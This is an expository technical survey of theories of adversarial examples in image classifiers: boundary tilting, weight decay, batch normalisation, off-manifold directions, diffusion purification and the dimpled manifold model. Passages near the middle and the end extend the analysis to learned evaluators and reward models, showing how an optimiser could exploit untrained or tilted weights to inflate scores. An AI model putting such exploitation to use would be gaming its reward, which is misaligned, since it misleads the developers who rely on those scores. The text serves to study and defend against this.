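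To test the idea, they returned to their problem with black and white half-images, which originally had no adversarial examples, and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. No classifier could then do better than a 2.5% error rate on new data. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that leave as wide a gap as possible between the boundary and the nearest training images. A regularised version, which may leave some training images on the wrong side, had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of 0.032 of a right angle. An unregularised version got every training image right and had a deviation angle of 0.97 of a right angle. Although this classifier was linear, its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like static, much like the panda's.

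Handwritten 3s and 7s gave a similar result. As regularisation weakened over seven levels, the deviation angle rose from 0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle. Test error was lowest in the middle of this range. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights tilted towards directions in which the data varied little.

Tanay and Griffin use the deviation angle to sort adversarial examples into three types. They set the cutoff at the angle of the most accurate linear classifier possible or, if several tie, the least tilted one.

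- **Type 0** adversarial examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier itself.
- **Type 1** adversarial examples affect classifiers tilted no further than the most accurate one. The tilt makes them more vulnerable but can also make them more accurate.
- **Type 2** adversarial examples affect classifiers tilted further than that. Some other linear classifier is at least as accurate and less vulnerable.

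On the digits, the strongest regularisation gave type 0, the next three levels gave type 1, and the weakest three gave type 2. Only the type 2 perturbations looked like those that fool deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore guessed that type 2 also affects deep networks, through some non-linear equivalent of tilting.

### Weight decay

If they are right, stronger regularisation should make deep networks more robust. The usual method is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Tanay and Griffin (2018) explained in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* why this should reduce the tilt. Multiplying a linear classifier's weights and offset by ten makes every score ten times larger without moving the boundary. With large weights, the loss on correctly classified images is close to zero, so training mostly adjusts to the misclassified ones. With small weights,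 every image contributes, and lowering the loss means increasing the average distance to the boundary. For two classes of equal size, that distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|j-i\|\cos\delta$, which is largest when there is no tilt.

Tanay and Griffin trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. Attacks on the copy with higher weight decay needed larger changes to the images, and those changes made more sense to people. However, they acknowledged that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear.

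Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, found the same contrast. For a linear classifier of 3s and 7s, weight decay (together with starting weights based on the average digits) cut the error rate under a one-step attack from 99% to 59%, but raised ordinary error from 1.6% to 4%. On CIFAR-10, adding weight decay to the adversarial training of a four-layer network usually raised accuracy under attack by only 3 to 6 percentage points when perturbations were limited to less than 16/255. They still maintained that most adversarial examples seen in practice are type 2.

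*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that changing the weight decay can alter a large network's robustness without affecting its ordinary accuracy. This fits the tilting account, in which accuracy barely constrains the angle of the boundary. However, adjusting weight decay does not come close to making networks robust.

One of the 2016 experiments suggests why weight decay is not enough. Before training on the 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel to have the same variance. Pixels near the edge of the image, which rarely change, then varied as much as the rest, and a penalty on the weights no longer discouraged the classifier from relying on them. Test error was only 1.2%, but the deviation angle was 0.95 of a right angle, larger than for any classifier trained on the raw pixels. When they instead rescaled every independent direction of variation, the angle was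 indistinguishable from a right angle, and changes of about $10^{-18}$ could fool the classifier.

A weight penalty therefore controls the tilt only when the weights act directly on pixels. In a deep network, every layer after the first acts on learned features, and even with small weights there, the network can be very sensitive to some pattern of pixels.

### Batch normalisation

Many deep networks do a similar rescaling internally. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each unit's values over a batch of images and divides by their standard deviation, which usually speeds up training. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained networks with and without it. For an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised ordinary accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under attack, at a budget of roughly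 2/255, from 52.9% to 35.7%.

It is less clear that tilting is responsible. Batch normalisation also cut the same network's accuracy on noisy images from 79% to 73%, but moderate tilting should hardly affect accuracy under random noise. Galloway and colleagues argued that normalising discards information about how far apart inputs are. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) describes tilting as their explanation and proposes instead that adversarial images shift the averages that batch normalisation relies on.

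The same experiments also weaken the case that vulnerability must grow with image size. Galloway and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits from 28 to 84 pixels per side and attacked small networks with a perturbation budget of 0.1. They point out that batch normalisation confounded Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments.

| Network | Accuracy under attack, 28 pixels | Accuracy under attack, 84 pixels |
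|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, no weight decay | 22.9% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 66.7% | 47.6% |
| Weight decay, no batch normalisation | not reported | 87.9% |

With weight decay, accuracy under attack was also 87.9% at 56 pixels, so image size made no difference over that range. These are small networks on an easy task, though, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

### Tilting without overfitting

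A boundary can also tilt when the training data contain no noise. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) traced this to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which penalises a low probability on the right label.

Suppose again that images have two pixels. The first is 4 in one class and 6 in the other, and the second is 1 in every image. The best boundary ignores the second pixel and puts the dividing line at 5, a distance of 1 from both classes. A linear classifier needs an offset of −5 to do this. But a pixel that always equals 1 works just like an offset, and gradient descent on cross-entropy ends up splitting the job between the two. The score, up to an overall scale, becomes

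$$(\text{first pixel}) - 2.5 \times (\text{second pixel}) - 2.5.$$

Both classes still get the right label, but they are now only 0.37 from the boundary, and the deviation angle is 68 degrees.

Nar and colleagues proved the general version for linearly separable classes. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible distance between the boundary and the nearest training image. Suppose the images have the same value $\Delta_k$ along each of several perpendicular directions. Scale the weights so that the closest scores from opposite classes differ by 2, and call the learned offset $B$. Then the distance that training achieves is at most

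$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2 + B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}.$$

This mechanism explains transfer better than overfitting does. If the tilt depended on a few odd training images, networks trained on separate halves of a dataset should tilt in different directions. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transfer between such networks. A pixel that is constant across the whole dataset would tilt both networks the same way. (Nar and colleagues don't make this argument about transfer.)

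Their remedy, differential training, computes the loss on the difference between the network's scores for two images from opposite classes, so anything constant across the dataset cancels out. A four-layer network trained this way to tell CIFAR-10 planes from horses reached 94.65% test accuracy, compared with 93.65% using cross-entropy. Projected gradient descent then failed to find small adversarial perturbations for most images. They doubted that ordinary regularisation would achieve the same, because training can still push the weights in directions that the loss doesn't penalise.

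Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, also attribute adversarial examples to directions of low variance, but they think the problem is that training stops too early. In their example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, and the presence of a beak distinguishes those whose wing lengths overlap. Wing length varies a lot, so the model learns to use it quickly. The beak varies little, and they proved that for linear models the number of steps needed to learn such a feature grows with the ratio of the two variances. If the variances are 1 and one millionth, that ratio is a million. Long before the model has learned to use the beak, its loss is close to zero and its accuracy is high, but its decision boundary is still badly placed.

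On this account, ordinary training should eventually produce robust networks. Haldar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 4,000 passes through the data without adversarial training and reported about 60% accuracy under attack at 8/255. That would beat the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which is a reason to doubt the result. Haldar and colleagues tested their network only with projected gradient descent, and after so much training the loss may be too flat around each image for a gradient attack to make progress.

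The result also seems to conflict with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that prolonged training damages robustness. Batch normalisation may partly explain the conflict, since Haldar and colleagues saw no improvement in networks that used it.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues give the most direct evidence against overfitting in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They perturbed training images so that a network gave them wrong labels, then trained a new network on the perturbed images with those labels. The new network still did well on ordinary test images. If the perturbations had contained only accidents of one training set, the new network should have learned nothing useful. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, at least some of these adversarial examples look more like type 1 than type 2. Ilyas and colleagues do not rule out tilting as an additional cause.

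### Which types better training could remove

Type 2 adversarial examples come from overfitting, so a better training method could in principle remove them without losing accuracy. Tanay and Griffin were not sure that such a method exists for deep networks, which often have more parameters than training images. More varied data could also help, by leaving fewer directions in which the inputs barely vary. Haldar and colleagues argue that adversarial training works because its perturbations add variance in those directions, so the network learns them faster.

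A linear classifier can avoid Type 1 adversarial examples only by giving up features that help it classify correctly, and more data won't change that. Type 0 arises because the classes are not mirror images of each other across any flat boundary. Tanay and Griffin attributed both types to the limited expressiveness of linear models, so a larger, non-linear network might avoid them.

By inference, the tilting calculation also applies to learned evaluators. Suppose a linear evaluator scores answers on their quality, which has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, and on an irrelevant trait with a standard deviation of 0.001. At a tilt of 81 degrees, the trait's weight is 6.3 times that of quality. On ordinary answers the trait moves the score only about 0.6% as much as quality does, so a test on such answers would hardly detect its effect. But an optimiser that raises the trait by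 1 increases the score as much as improving quality by 6.3 standard deviations would. Training on answers in which the trait varies widely would fix this, but the developer would need to know which trait to vary.

Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers, using a loss on the difference between the two scores. In a linear reward model, this loss would prevent the tilt that Nar and colleagues found, because anything constant across all answers cancels out, but it may not help much in a deep model. When Nar and colleagues tried a pairwise loss of this form on a neural network, it failed to keep the boundary far from the inputs, and they had to switch to a squared-error version.

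The evaluator that scored cake recipes by their sugar failed far from its training data. An evaluator with no tilt could fail there too, because the strict condition concerns only real inputs and their mirror images.

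## Inputs off the data manifold

On the off-manifold account, training adjusts a network only where there are data, and natural data vary in few of the available directions. In the other directions, the network keeps the behaviour it started with, and an attacker can move an image along them until the label changes. The tilting account, by contrast, requires something in training, such as overfitting or the form of the loss, to push the decision boundary towards the data.

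Natural images vary little in most directions of pixel space. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 216 of 3,072 directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 of 784 do so for handwritten digits. These counts are for flat subspaces, and a curved surface that fits the images can have even fewer dimensions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate that the images in one CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions, whereas the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class spread over nearly all 3,072.

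### Weights that training never changes

Take a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$, whose sign gives the label. For a training image $x$ with label $y$ (either 1 or −1), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w L = -c\,y\,x,$$

where $c$ is a positive number that shrinks as the classifier becomes more confidently right. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a multiple of some training image to the weights. If a corner pixel is 0 in every image, its weight never changes. (In Nar and colleagues' example the constant pixel was 1, so training did change its weight.)

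The same is true of any direction perpendicular to all the training images, even if no single pixel is constant. Suppose the images lie in a flat subspace $P$, and split the weights into a part $w_P$ within $P$ and a part $w_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Training changes only $w_P$. Since $w_\perp$ contributes nothing to the score of any image in $P$, it affects neither the training loss nor the accuracy on ordinary test images. But an attacker can use it. The shortest perpendicular change that cancels a score of $s$ is

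$$\delta = -\frac{s}{\|w_\perp\|^2}\,w_\perp, \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{|s|}{\|w_\perp\|},$$

and anything slightly longer flips the label.

Suppose an image has 3,072 values of typical size 1, the data fill exactly 216 directions, and the starting weights are random with variance 1/3,072. The leftover part $w_\perp$ covers the other 2,856 directions and has length about 0.96. If the image's score is 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, a change of length 2.07 along $w_\perp$ cancels it. That is 3.7% of the image's length of about 55. Random noise of the same length would typically shift the score by only 0.04 through $w_\perp$.

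This calculation is nearly the same as the one for an untrained network, because training has not changed the network in these directions. This suggests one way that the theorems about random networks could still matter after training.

### Codimension

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) focus on codimension, the dimension of the input space minus that of the data manifold. They argue that a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong just off it. To resist every perturbation up to $\epsilon$, it has to be right at every point within $\epsilon$ of the manifold. These points form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has only two.

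Adversarial training works on balls of radius $\epsilon$ around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bounded the share of the tube that these balls can fill. For a manifold $M$ of $k$ dimensions in a space of $d$ dimensions, with $N$ training points, it is at most

$$\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}} \cdot \frac{\epsilon^k N}{\mathrm{vol}(M)},$$

where $V_j$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $j$ dimensions and $\mathrm{vol}(M)$ is the size of the manifold (its area, if it is a surface). Take a flat square sheet with sides of length 20 and place 200 training points on it in a grid. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover the whole sheet. The bound on their share of the tube, however, comes to $\pi/d$, which is 3.1% in 100 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072.

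A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, does better here. The region closest to a given training point extends a long way off the manifold, so the classifier also labels inputs there correctly. For two parallel flat sheets of $k$ dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a method with guarantees only inside the balls around the training points needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training points as nearest neighbour to guarantee the same robustness. If $k$ is 20, that is at least 1,024 times as many.

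This comparison is about guarantees. In practice, networks don't behave arbitrarily outside the balls. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood attacks on almost half of the test images, even though it hadn't trained on any of them.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained ordinary networks to tell apart two concentric circles, with 1,000 training points on each, and placed the circles in spaces with more and more dimensions. The task stayed the same, but the networks became steadily easier to attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier still correctly labelled the adversarial examples made for the networks.

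Robustness may also require a larger network. The circles have radii of 1 and 3, and a ReLU network's decision boundary in the plane consists of straight segments. Three segments are enough to separate the circles, but a boundary that stays at least 0.9 away from both needs at least eight. For spheres, the number of linear pieces required can grow exponentially with the dimension.

### A theorem about trained networks

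Melamed and colleagues extended the argument about untrained weights to networks with one hidden layer,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0),$$

where training changes the weights $w_i$ but leaves each output weight $u_i$ at its starting value of $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. The training data lie in a flat subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions empty. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active on an image in that subspace, then with high probability the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has length at least

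$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

With half the units active and 2,856 of 3,072 directions empty, this is 0.48. If the slope stayed constant, a score of 2 would fall to zero within a distance of about 4.1, or 7.5% of the image's length.

A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the label will flip, so they proved a second theorem. It constructs a perturbation from the leftover starting weights that pushes up the hidden units counting against the current label without pushing up those in its favour. The same direction, or its reverse, works for every image in the subspace. The length needed is at most

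$$8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active units that count against the current label.

The second theorem shows how vulnerability scales with dimension, but it has little bearing on networks of realistic size. It requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which for the CIFAR-10 figures allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of their proof technique. If a quarter of the units are active and count against the label, the bound on the perturbation's length is 47 times the score, so for a score of 1 it is almost the length of the image.

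They also analysed two remedies. The first is to start from smaller weights. Reducing their standard deviation from $1/\sqrt{d}$ to $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ limits the perpendicular gradient to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so flipping a typical label should require a change about as large as the image. The second is weight decay, which multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the decay strength. If each step shrinks them by 0.005%, about 87,000 steps have the same effect as the smaller start.

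Leftover starting weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation for real networks. If they were, weight decay should remove most adversarial examples, but deep networks trained with it remain vulnerable. Leftover weights also cannot explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks that start from different random weights have unrelated leftovers, so in the linear example a perturbation that shifts one classifier's score by 2 would typically shift the other's by about 0.04. Szegedy and colleagues found much stronger transfer.

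Real images also don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. The 2,856 "empty" directions of CIFAR-10 contain 5% of the variance, so training adjusts the weights along them, but only weakly. Boundaries tilt under these conditions. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem, and the dimpled manifold model describes how a boundary might stay close to one.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

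Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found adversarial examples among inputs that the data distribution could produce. Directions without data therefore cannot account for all adversarial examples.

"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" (Stutz et al., 2019) uses a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with each letter randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, so the data manifold is known exactly. For each ordinary adversarial example, the closest image that the same letter and font could produce was almost always the original image, so the perturbations pointed almost straight off the manifold.

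That result is weaker evidence for the off-manifold account than it seems, because almost any perturbation not designed to follow the manifold would leave it at nearly a right angle. Six numbers describe the transformations, while an image has 784 pixels, so a random pattern would have less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold. The angle alone doesn't show that leaving the manifold caused the mistake.

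Stutz and colleagues then attacked the networks by changing only the transformations, so that every image was still a valid picture of the same letter. They found adversarial examples, but these were much harder to find. For real datasets, they approximated the manifold with a generative model for each class (a network that produces new images of that class). The resulting attacks made changes that people can recognise, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

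Stutz and colleagues regard these on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on images that could have been in the test set. To check this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of attacks not restricted to the manifold hardly changed.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, strengthened the objection with a task in which every test point lies on the manifold. The two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An iterated attack that moved the point back onto the sphere after every step still found errors. These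 were an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They proved that any classifier with errors on the inner sphere must have them close to most points. If a share $\mu$ of the sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

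where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches nearly that far. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of about 0.10. Doubling that distance means cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to the bound.

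One of the designs shows how a network can have errors that random tests miss. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. After it was trained on a million points, most of the coefficients lay outside that range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker can instead move to a point on a single axis. If the coefficient there is 1.2, the sum is 1.2, and the network classifies a point on the inner sphere as belonging to the outer one.

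The same design reached a perfect solution when it was trained on fresh points throughout. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect solution and continued training on a limited set of points, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, even though the average test loss kept falling.

The task itself doesn't force a classifier to make errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links any two points closer than a fixed threshold. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a threshold just above 1.41 links the inner points to each other and leaves the outer ones isolated. This gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

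### Different causes and different cures

These results refute the claim that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but they don't show that the ones found for photographs lie on it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that Gilmer and colleagues' spheres were undersampled. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own experiments, networks had plenty of training points on circles and still failed just off them. The spheres also have a codimension of 1, so only one dimension leads off the manifold, whereas natural images have a high codimension. If a class of images has only about 20 dimensions, the same formula would allow a 1% error rate with an average distance to the nearest error of roughly half the sphere's radius.

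Gilmer and colleagues made a similar comparison for handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A convolutional network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, yet its errors were only 1.3 away. Test error alone therefore can't explain why real networks' errors are so close to the data.

On-manifold and off-manifold errors also respond to different changes in training. More training data helped Stutz and colleagues' networks against on-manifold attacks but did little against ordinary ones. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace, then attacked 200 of the digits. Smaller starting weights made both off-subspace and unrestricted attacks much harder but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

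### Moving inputs back towards the data

If leaving the manifold causes most errors, moving each image back towards the manifold before classifying it should help. This defence is called purification. The usual version adds random noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

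DiffPure's developers reported that their well-known diffusion purifier had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The attacks in early tests only approximated the gradient, because computing it in full through the purifier's many random cleaning steps takes a lot of memory. Later tests with full gradients found a robust accuracy of about 46%. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) saved memory by recomputing each step when they needed it. Under their attack, two diffusion purifiers had robust accuracies of 42.75% and 35.29%, and a purifier built on another kind of generative model had 6.08%.

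Part of the remaining robustness comes from the purifier's randomness, because the attacker prepares a perturbation against some random draws and the purifier then uses others. When Liu and Wei (2025) used the same draws for the attack and the test in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, robust accuracy fell to 23.7%. An attacker wouldn't normally know the draws, so this figure understates how well a purifier works in use, but it is a better estimate of how much the cleaning itself contributes.

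Liu and Wei also found that purification doesn't restore the original image. The purified image was typically more than three times as far from the original as the attacked image was. But with the random draws fixed, the purifier shrank the differences between neighbouring images to about a quarter of their size, and purifiers that shrank them more gave higher robust accuracy. The shrinking mostly affected differences off the manifold and largely preserved those along it. The off-manifold account therefore explains part of the protection, but much less than the early figures suggested.

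Attacks that stay closer to natural images are harder to remove. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0% robust accuracy against smooth, gradual changes, which aren't subject to the usual perturbation budget. A newer purifier held up much better. Du and colleagues found that purifiers protect unfamiliar kinds of image only to the extent that these resemble their training images.

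Developers of purifiers continue to report better results. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 66.23% across three norms, but some of its tests use approximate gradients, a practice that made earlier purifiers look stronger than they were. *FlowPure* (2025) proposes another purifier but concedes that none of the methods it tested is practical against an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

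### Where an evaluator has no training signal

These experiments are on classifiers, so the predictions for learned evaluators are inferences. Suppose a linear evaluator scores answers on 1,000 traits, but 990 of them are zero in every training answer. The weights on those 990 traits keep their random starting values, with a typical size of about 0.03. An optimiser can gain about 25 points by setting each of these traits to 1 or −1, whichever raises the score, even if a good ordinary answer scores only 5. Tests on ordinary answers would never detect this, because the unused traits are zero in those answers too.

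Training on more answers of the same kind would not change those 990 weights. Training on pairs of answers would not change them either, because the difference between two ordinary answers is also zero on every unused trait. A larger network would have more untrained weights.

Weight decay or smaller starting weights would remove the 25 points, but that isn't enough for an evaluator. A classifier should ignore a perturbation that doesn't change the true label, so a weight of zero is correct. For an evaluator, though, a trait absent from the training answers may make an answer much worse. If no training answer contained invented citations, an evaluator that gives them zero weight will score an answer full of them as highly as one with none. Constraints can stop an evaluator from rewarding unfamiliar traits, but to penalize the bad ones it needs information about which traits are bad, usually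 from labelled examples.

In the linear case, each new labelled answer can fix the evaluator's weights along at most one more direction, so covering all 990 would take at least 990 well-chosen answers. A developer could focus on the directions that matter by having people score the optimiser's outputs and retraining the evaluator on those scores. After each round, though, the optimiser can move on to directions that the labelled answers still don't cover.

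## The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training plays a large part in bringing the decision boundary close to the images. It would play no part if weights left over from the random start were the whole explanation. In their model, training pulls the boundary towards the data manifold until the two almost coincide, then bends it slightly around each image. They regard this as the easiest way for the network to learn, with adversarial examples as a side effect.

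### Clinging and dimpling

The image manifold sits inside a much larger space, and the decision boundary runs through that larger space. Suppose the manifold is a sheet of paper floating at half height in a room, with two classes of images as clusters on it. The boundary could be a vertical wall that cuts through the paper about halfway between the clusters. People often picture the boundary this way, as a line on the paper, and an adversarial example would then have to travel far toward the other cluster. But the boundary could also be a second sheet lying almost flat against the paper, passing just under the images of one class and just over those of the other.

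Shamir and colleagues argue that training produces the second sheet. Suppose cats belong above the boundary and dogs below it, and the boundary starts at random well above some part of the paper. The dogs there are already on the correct side, so they have little effect. The cats are on the wrong side, so each training step pushes the boundary down towards them. Where the boundary starts too low, training pushes it up towards the dogs. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), the boundary lies close to the manifold. It then more slowly forms shallow dimples, downwards beneath each cat and upwards over each dog. Shamir and colleagues compare this to hammering a thin sheet of metal into shape.

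A boundary of this kind can pass under one cluster and over the next without conflict. A wall has to wind between the clusters, so its route around one restricts its route around the others.

### A sketch with two coordinates

Suppose each image has two coordinates, and all images lie on a horizontal line at height 0.5. Cats and dogs alternate along it, 0.1 apart. The boundary is a shallow wave that passes 0.01 below each cat and 0.01 above each dog. Write $b(x)$ for its height at position $x$, and let the network's score for "cat" be

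$$s(x, y) = 400\,\big(y - b(x)\big).$$

Every cat scores 4 and every dog scores −4, which corresponds to 98% confidence in the right label. The vertical slope has to be 400 because the score must fall from 4 to 0 within a distance of 0.01.

The wavy decision boundary crosses the line midway between neighbours, so a cat has to move 0.05 sideways to change its label but only 0.01 downwards. At 0.02 downwards, the network classifies it as a dog with 98% confidence, although no real dogs lie there.

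The steep slope also makes training easier. With a slope of only 40, the same confidence would require dimples 0.1 deep, and the boundary would have to rise or fall by 0.2 between each cat and the next dog. Shamir and colleagues therefore attribute both easy training and nearby adversarial examples to the steep slope.

Real images have thousands of coordinates, so a change perpendicular to the manifold can be spread thinly across them. A change of length 0.3, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 0.005, or 1.4 steps on the 255-step scale. Because the change points away from the manifold, it doesn't make a panda look more like a gibbon.

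The model does less to explain why the perturbation looks like static. In an appendix, Shamir and colleagues attribute much of this to the attack, which changes every pixel by the same amount, however little the pixel matters. When they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, it followed the outline of the object.

### Deeper dimples and swapped labels

Adversarial training adds the displaced images to the training set with their true labels. In the sketch, a cat at height 0.48 now has to count as a cat, so the dimple beneath it must reach about 0.47. This makes the dimple three times as deep as before, and the boundary has to turn more sharply between neighbours. Shamir and colleagues say this is why adversarial training is harder and can reduce accuracy. The sideways distance to the boundary is still 0.05, but that is now only 1.7 times the vertical distance instead of five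 times. The gradient now points partly along the manifold, which would explain why perturbations made for adversarially trained networks look more like the target class.

They suggest that training on random noise also deepens the dimples, because most noise is perpendicular to the manifold. But the effect should be very small, since random noise rarely points at the boundary, and such training gave little protection in earlier experiments.

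The model also offers an explanation for why a network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on perturbed images with the wrong labels still did well on ordinary images. In the sketch, the attack moves each cat down to 0.48, where it gets the label "dog", and each dog up to 0.52, where it gets the label "cat". Suppose the new network also forms a boundary 0.01 from each training image. That boundary then passes at 0.49 where the cats were and at 0.51 where the dogs were, as the old one did, so the new network labels the original images correctly.

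This depends on the boundary following each displaced image closely. A flat boundary at 0.50 would fit the swapped labels just as well, and every original image would lie exactly on it. The dimpled manifold model is incomplete without a reason why training produces a wavy boundary instead. Shamir and colleagues say their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict that of Ilyas and colleagues.

### How it differs from the neighbouring accounts

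Between a neighbouring cat and dog, the wave looks like a tilted line, and Shamir and colleagues say their two-dimensional experiment reproduces Tanay and Griffin's tilting at that scale. Over the whole dataset, though, a single tilted boundary crosses the data once and gets further from the images on either side, whereas a dimpled one stays about equally close to all of them. Tanay and Griffin also blame overfitting, which regularisation should reduce, but dimples would form even with clean data and no overfitting.

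In the general off-manifold account, training does not change the network in directions without data. In the dimpled manifold model, training moves the decision boundary in those directions and may steepen the slope of the network's output there. The distance from the data to the boundary should therefore shrink during training, which researchers can measure.

### Experiments on synthetic data and photographs

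Shamir and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units on points along a line at height 0.5 in a square, and then on points in a flat sheet at height 0.5 in a cube. Plots made during training show the decision boundary moving to the data and then forming dimples. At the end of training, the gradients at the training points were almost perpendicular to the line or sheet.

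Because the height is set to 0.5, it acts as a constant non-zero input, like the one in Nar and colleagues' example, and training can change the weights on it. If the height were zero, gradient descent would not have changed those weights. The experiment therefore shows that clinging can happen when data are flat, but not that it must.

For real images, the manifold has to be estimated. Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They changed each number in the code slightly and recorded how the reconstruction changed. The changes in the reconstruction span a flat subspace that approximates the manifold near the image. The subspace had 16 dimensions for handwritten digits, 128 for CIFAR-10 planes and cars, and 3,584 for ImageNet goldfish and white sharks.

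They then ran projected gradient descent without restriction, confined to this subspace, and confined to the directions perpendicular to it. The first three columns of figures, from an appendix to *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, give the average Euclidean distance to an adversarial example. The last column gives $\sqrt{n/k}$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions and $k$ the number of subspace dimensions. An attack confined to a random $k$-dimensional subspace would have to go this many times further than an unrestricted one if the network were linear and its gradient favoured no direction.

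| Images | Unrestricted | Along the manifold | Perpendicular to it | Along ÷ unrestricted | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.01 | 3.68 | 1.05 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 0.305 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.849 | 0.152 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks along the manifold have to go four to six times further, while attacks off the manifold need almost no extra distance. But a random subspace would give similar numbers, except on CIFAR-10, where the manifold is harder to attack along than chance would predict. The angles are also close to chance. Unrestricted perturbations made an angle of roughly 74 to 80 degrees with the subspace, compared with 78 to 82 degrees expected for random vectors, and on digits and ImageNet the perturbations were less perpendicular than random vectors would be. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the digits task may be too close to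 linear for the effect to appear.

These results are compatible with the model, but they would also fit a network whose gradient had no relation to the manifold. The pictures are better evidence that the subspace captures something real. When the attack was restricted to the subspace, it coloured a plane and shortened its wings, making it look more like a bird.

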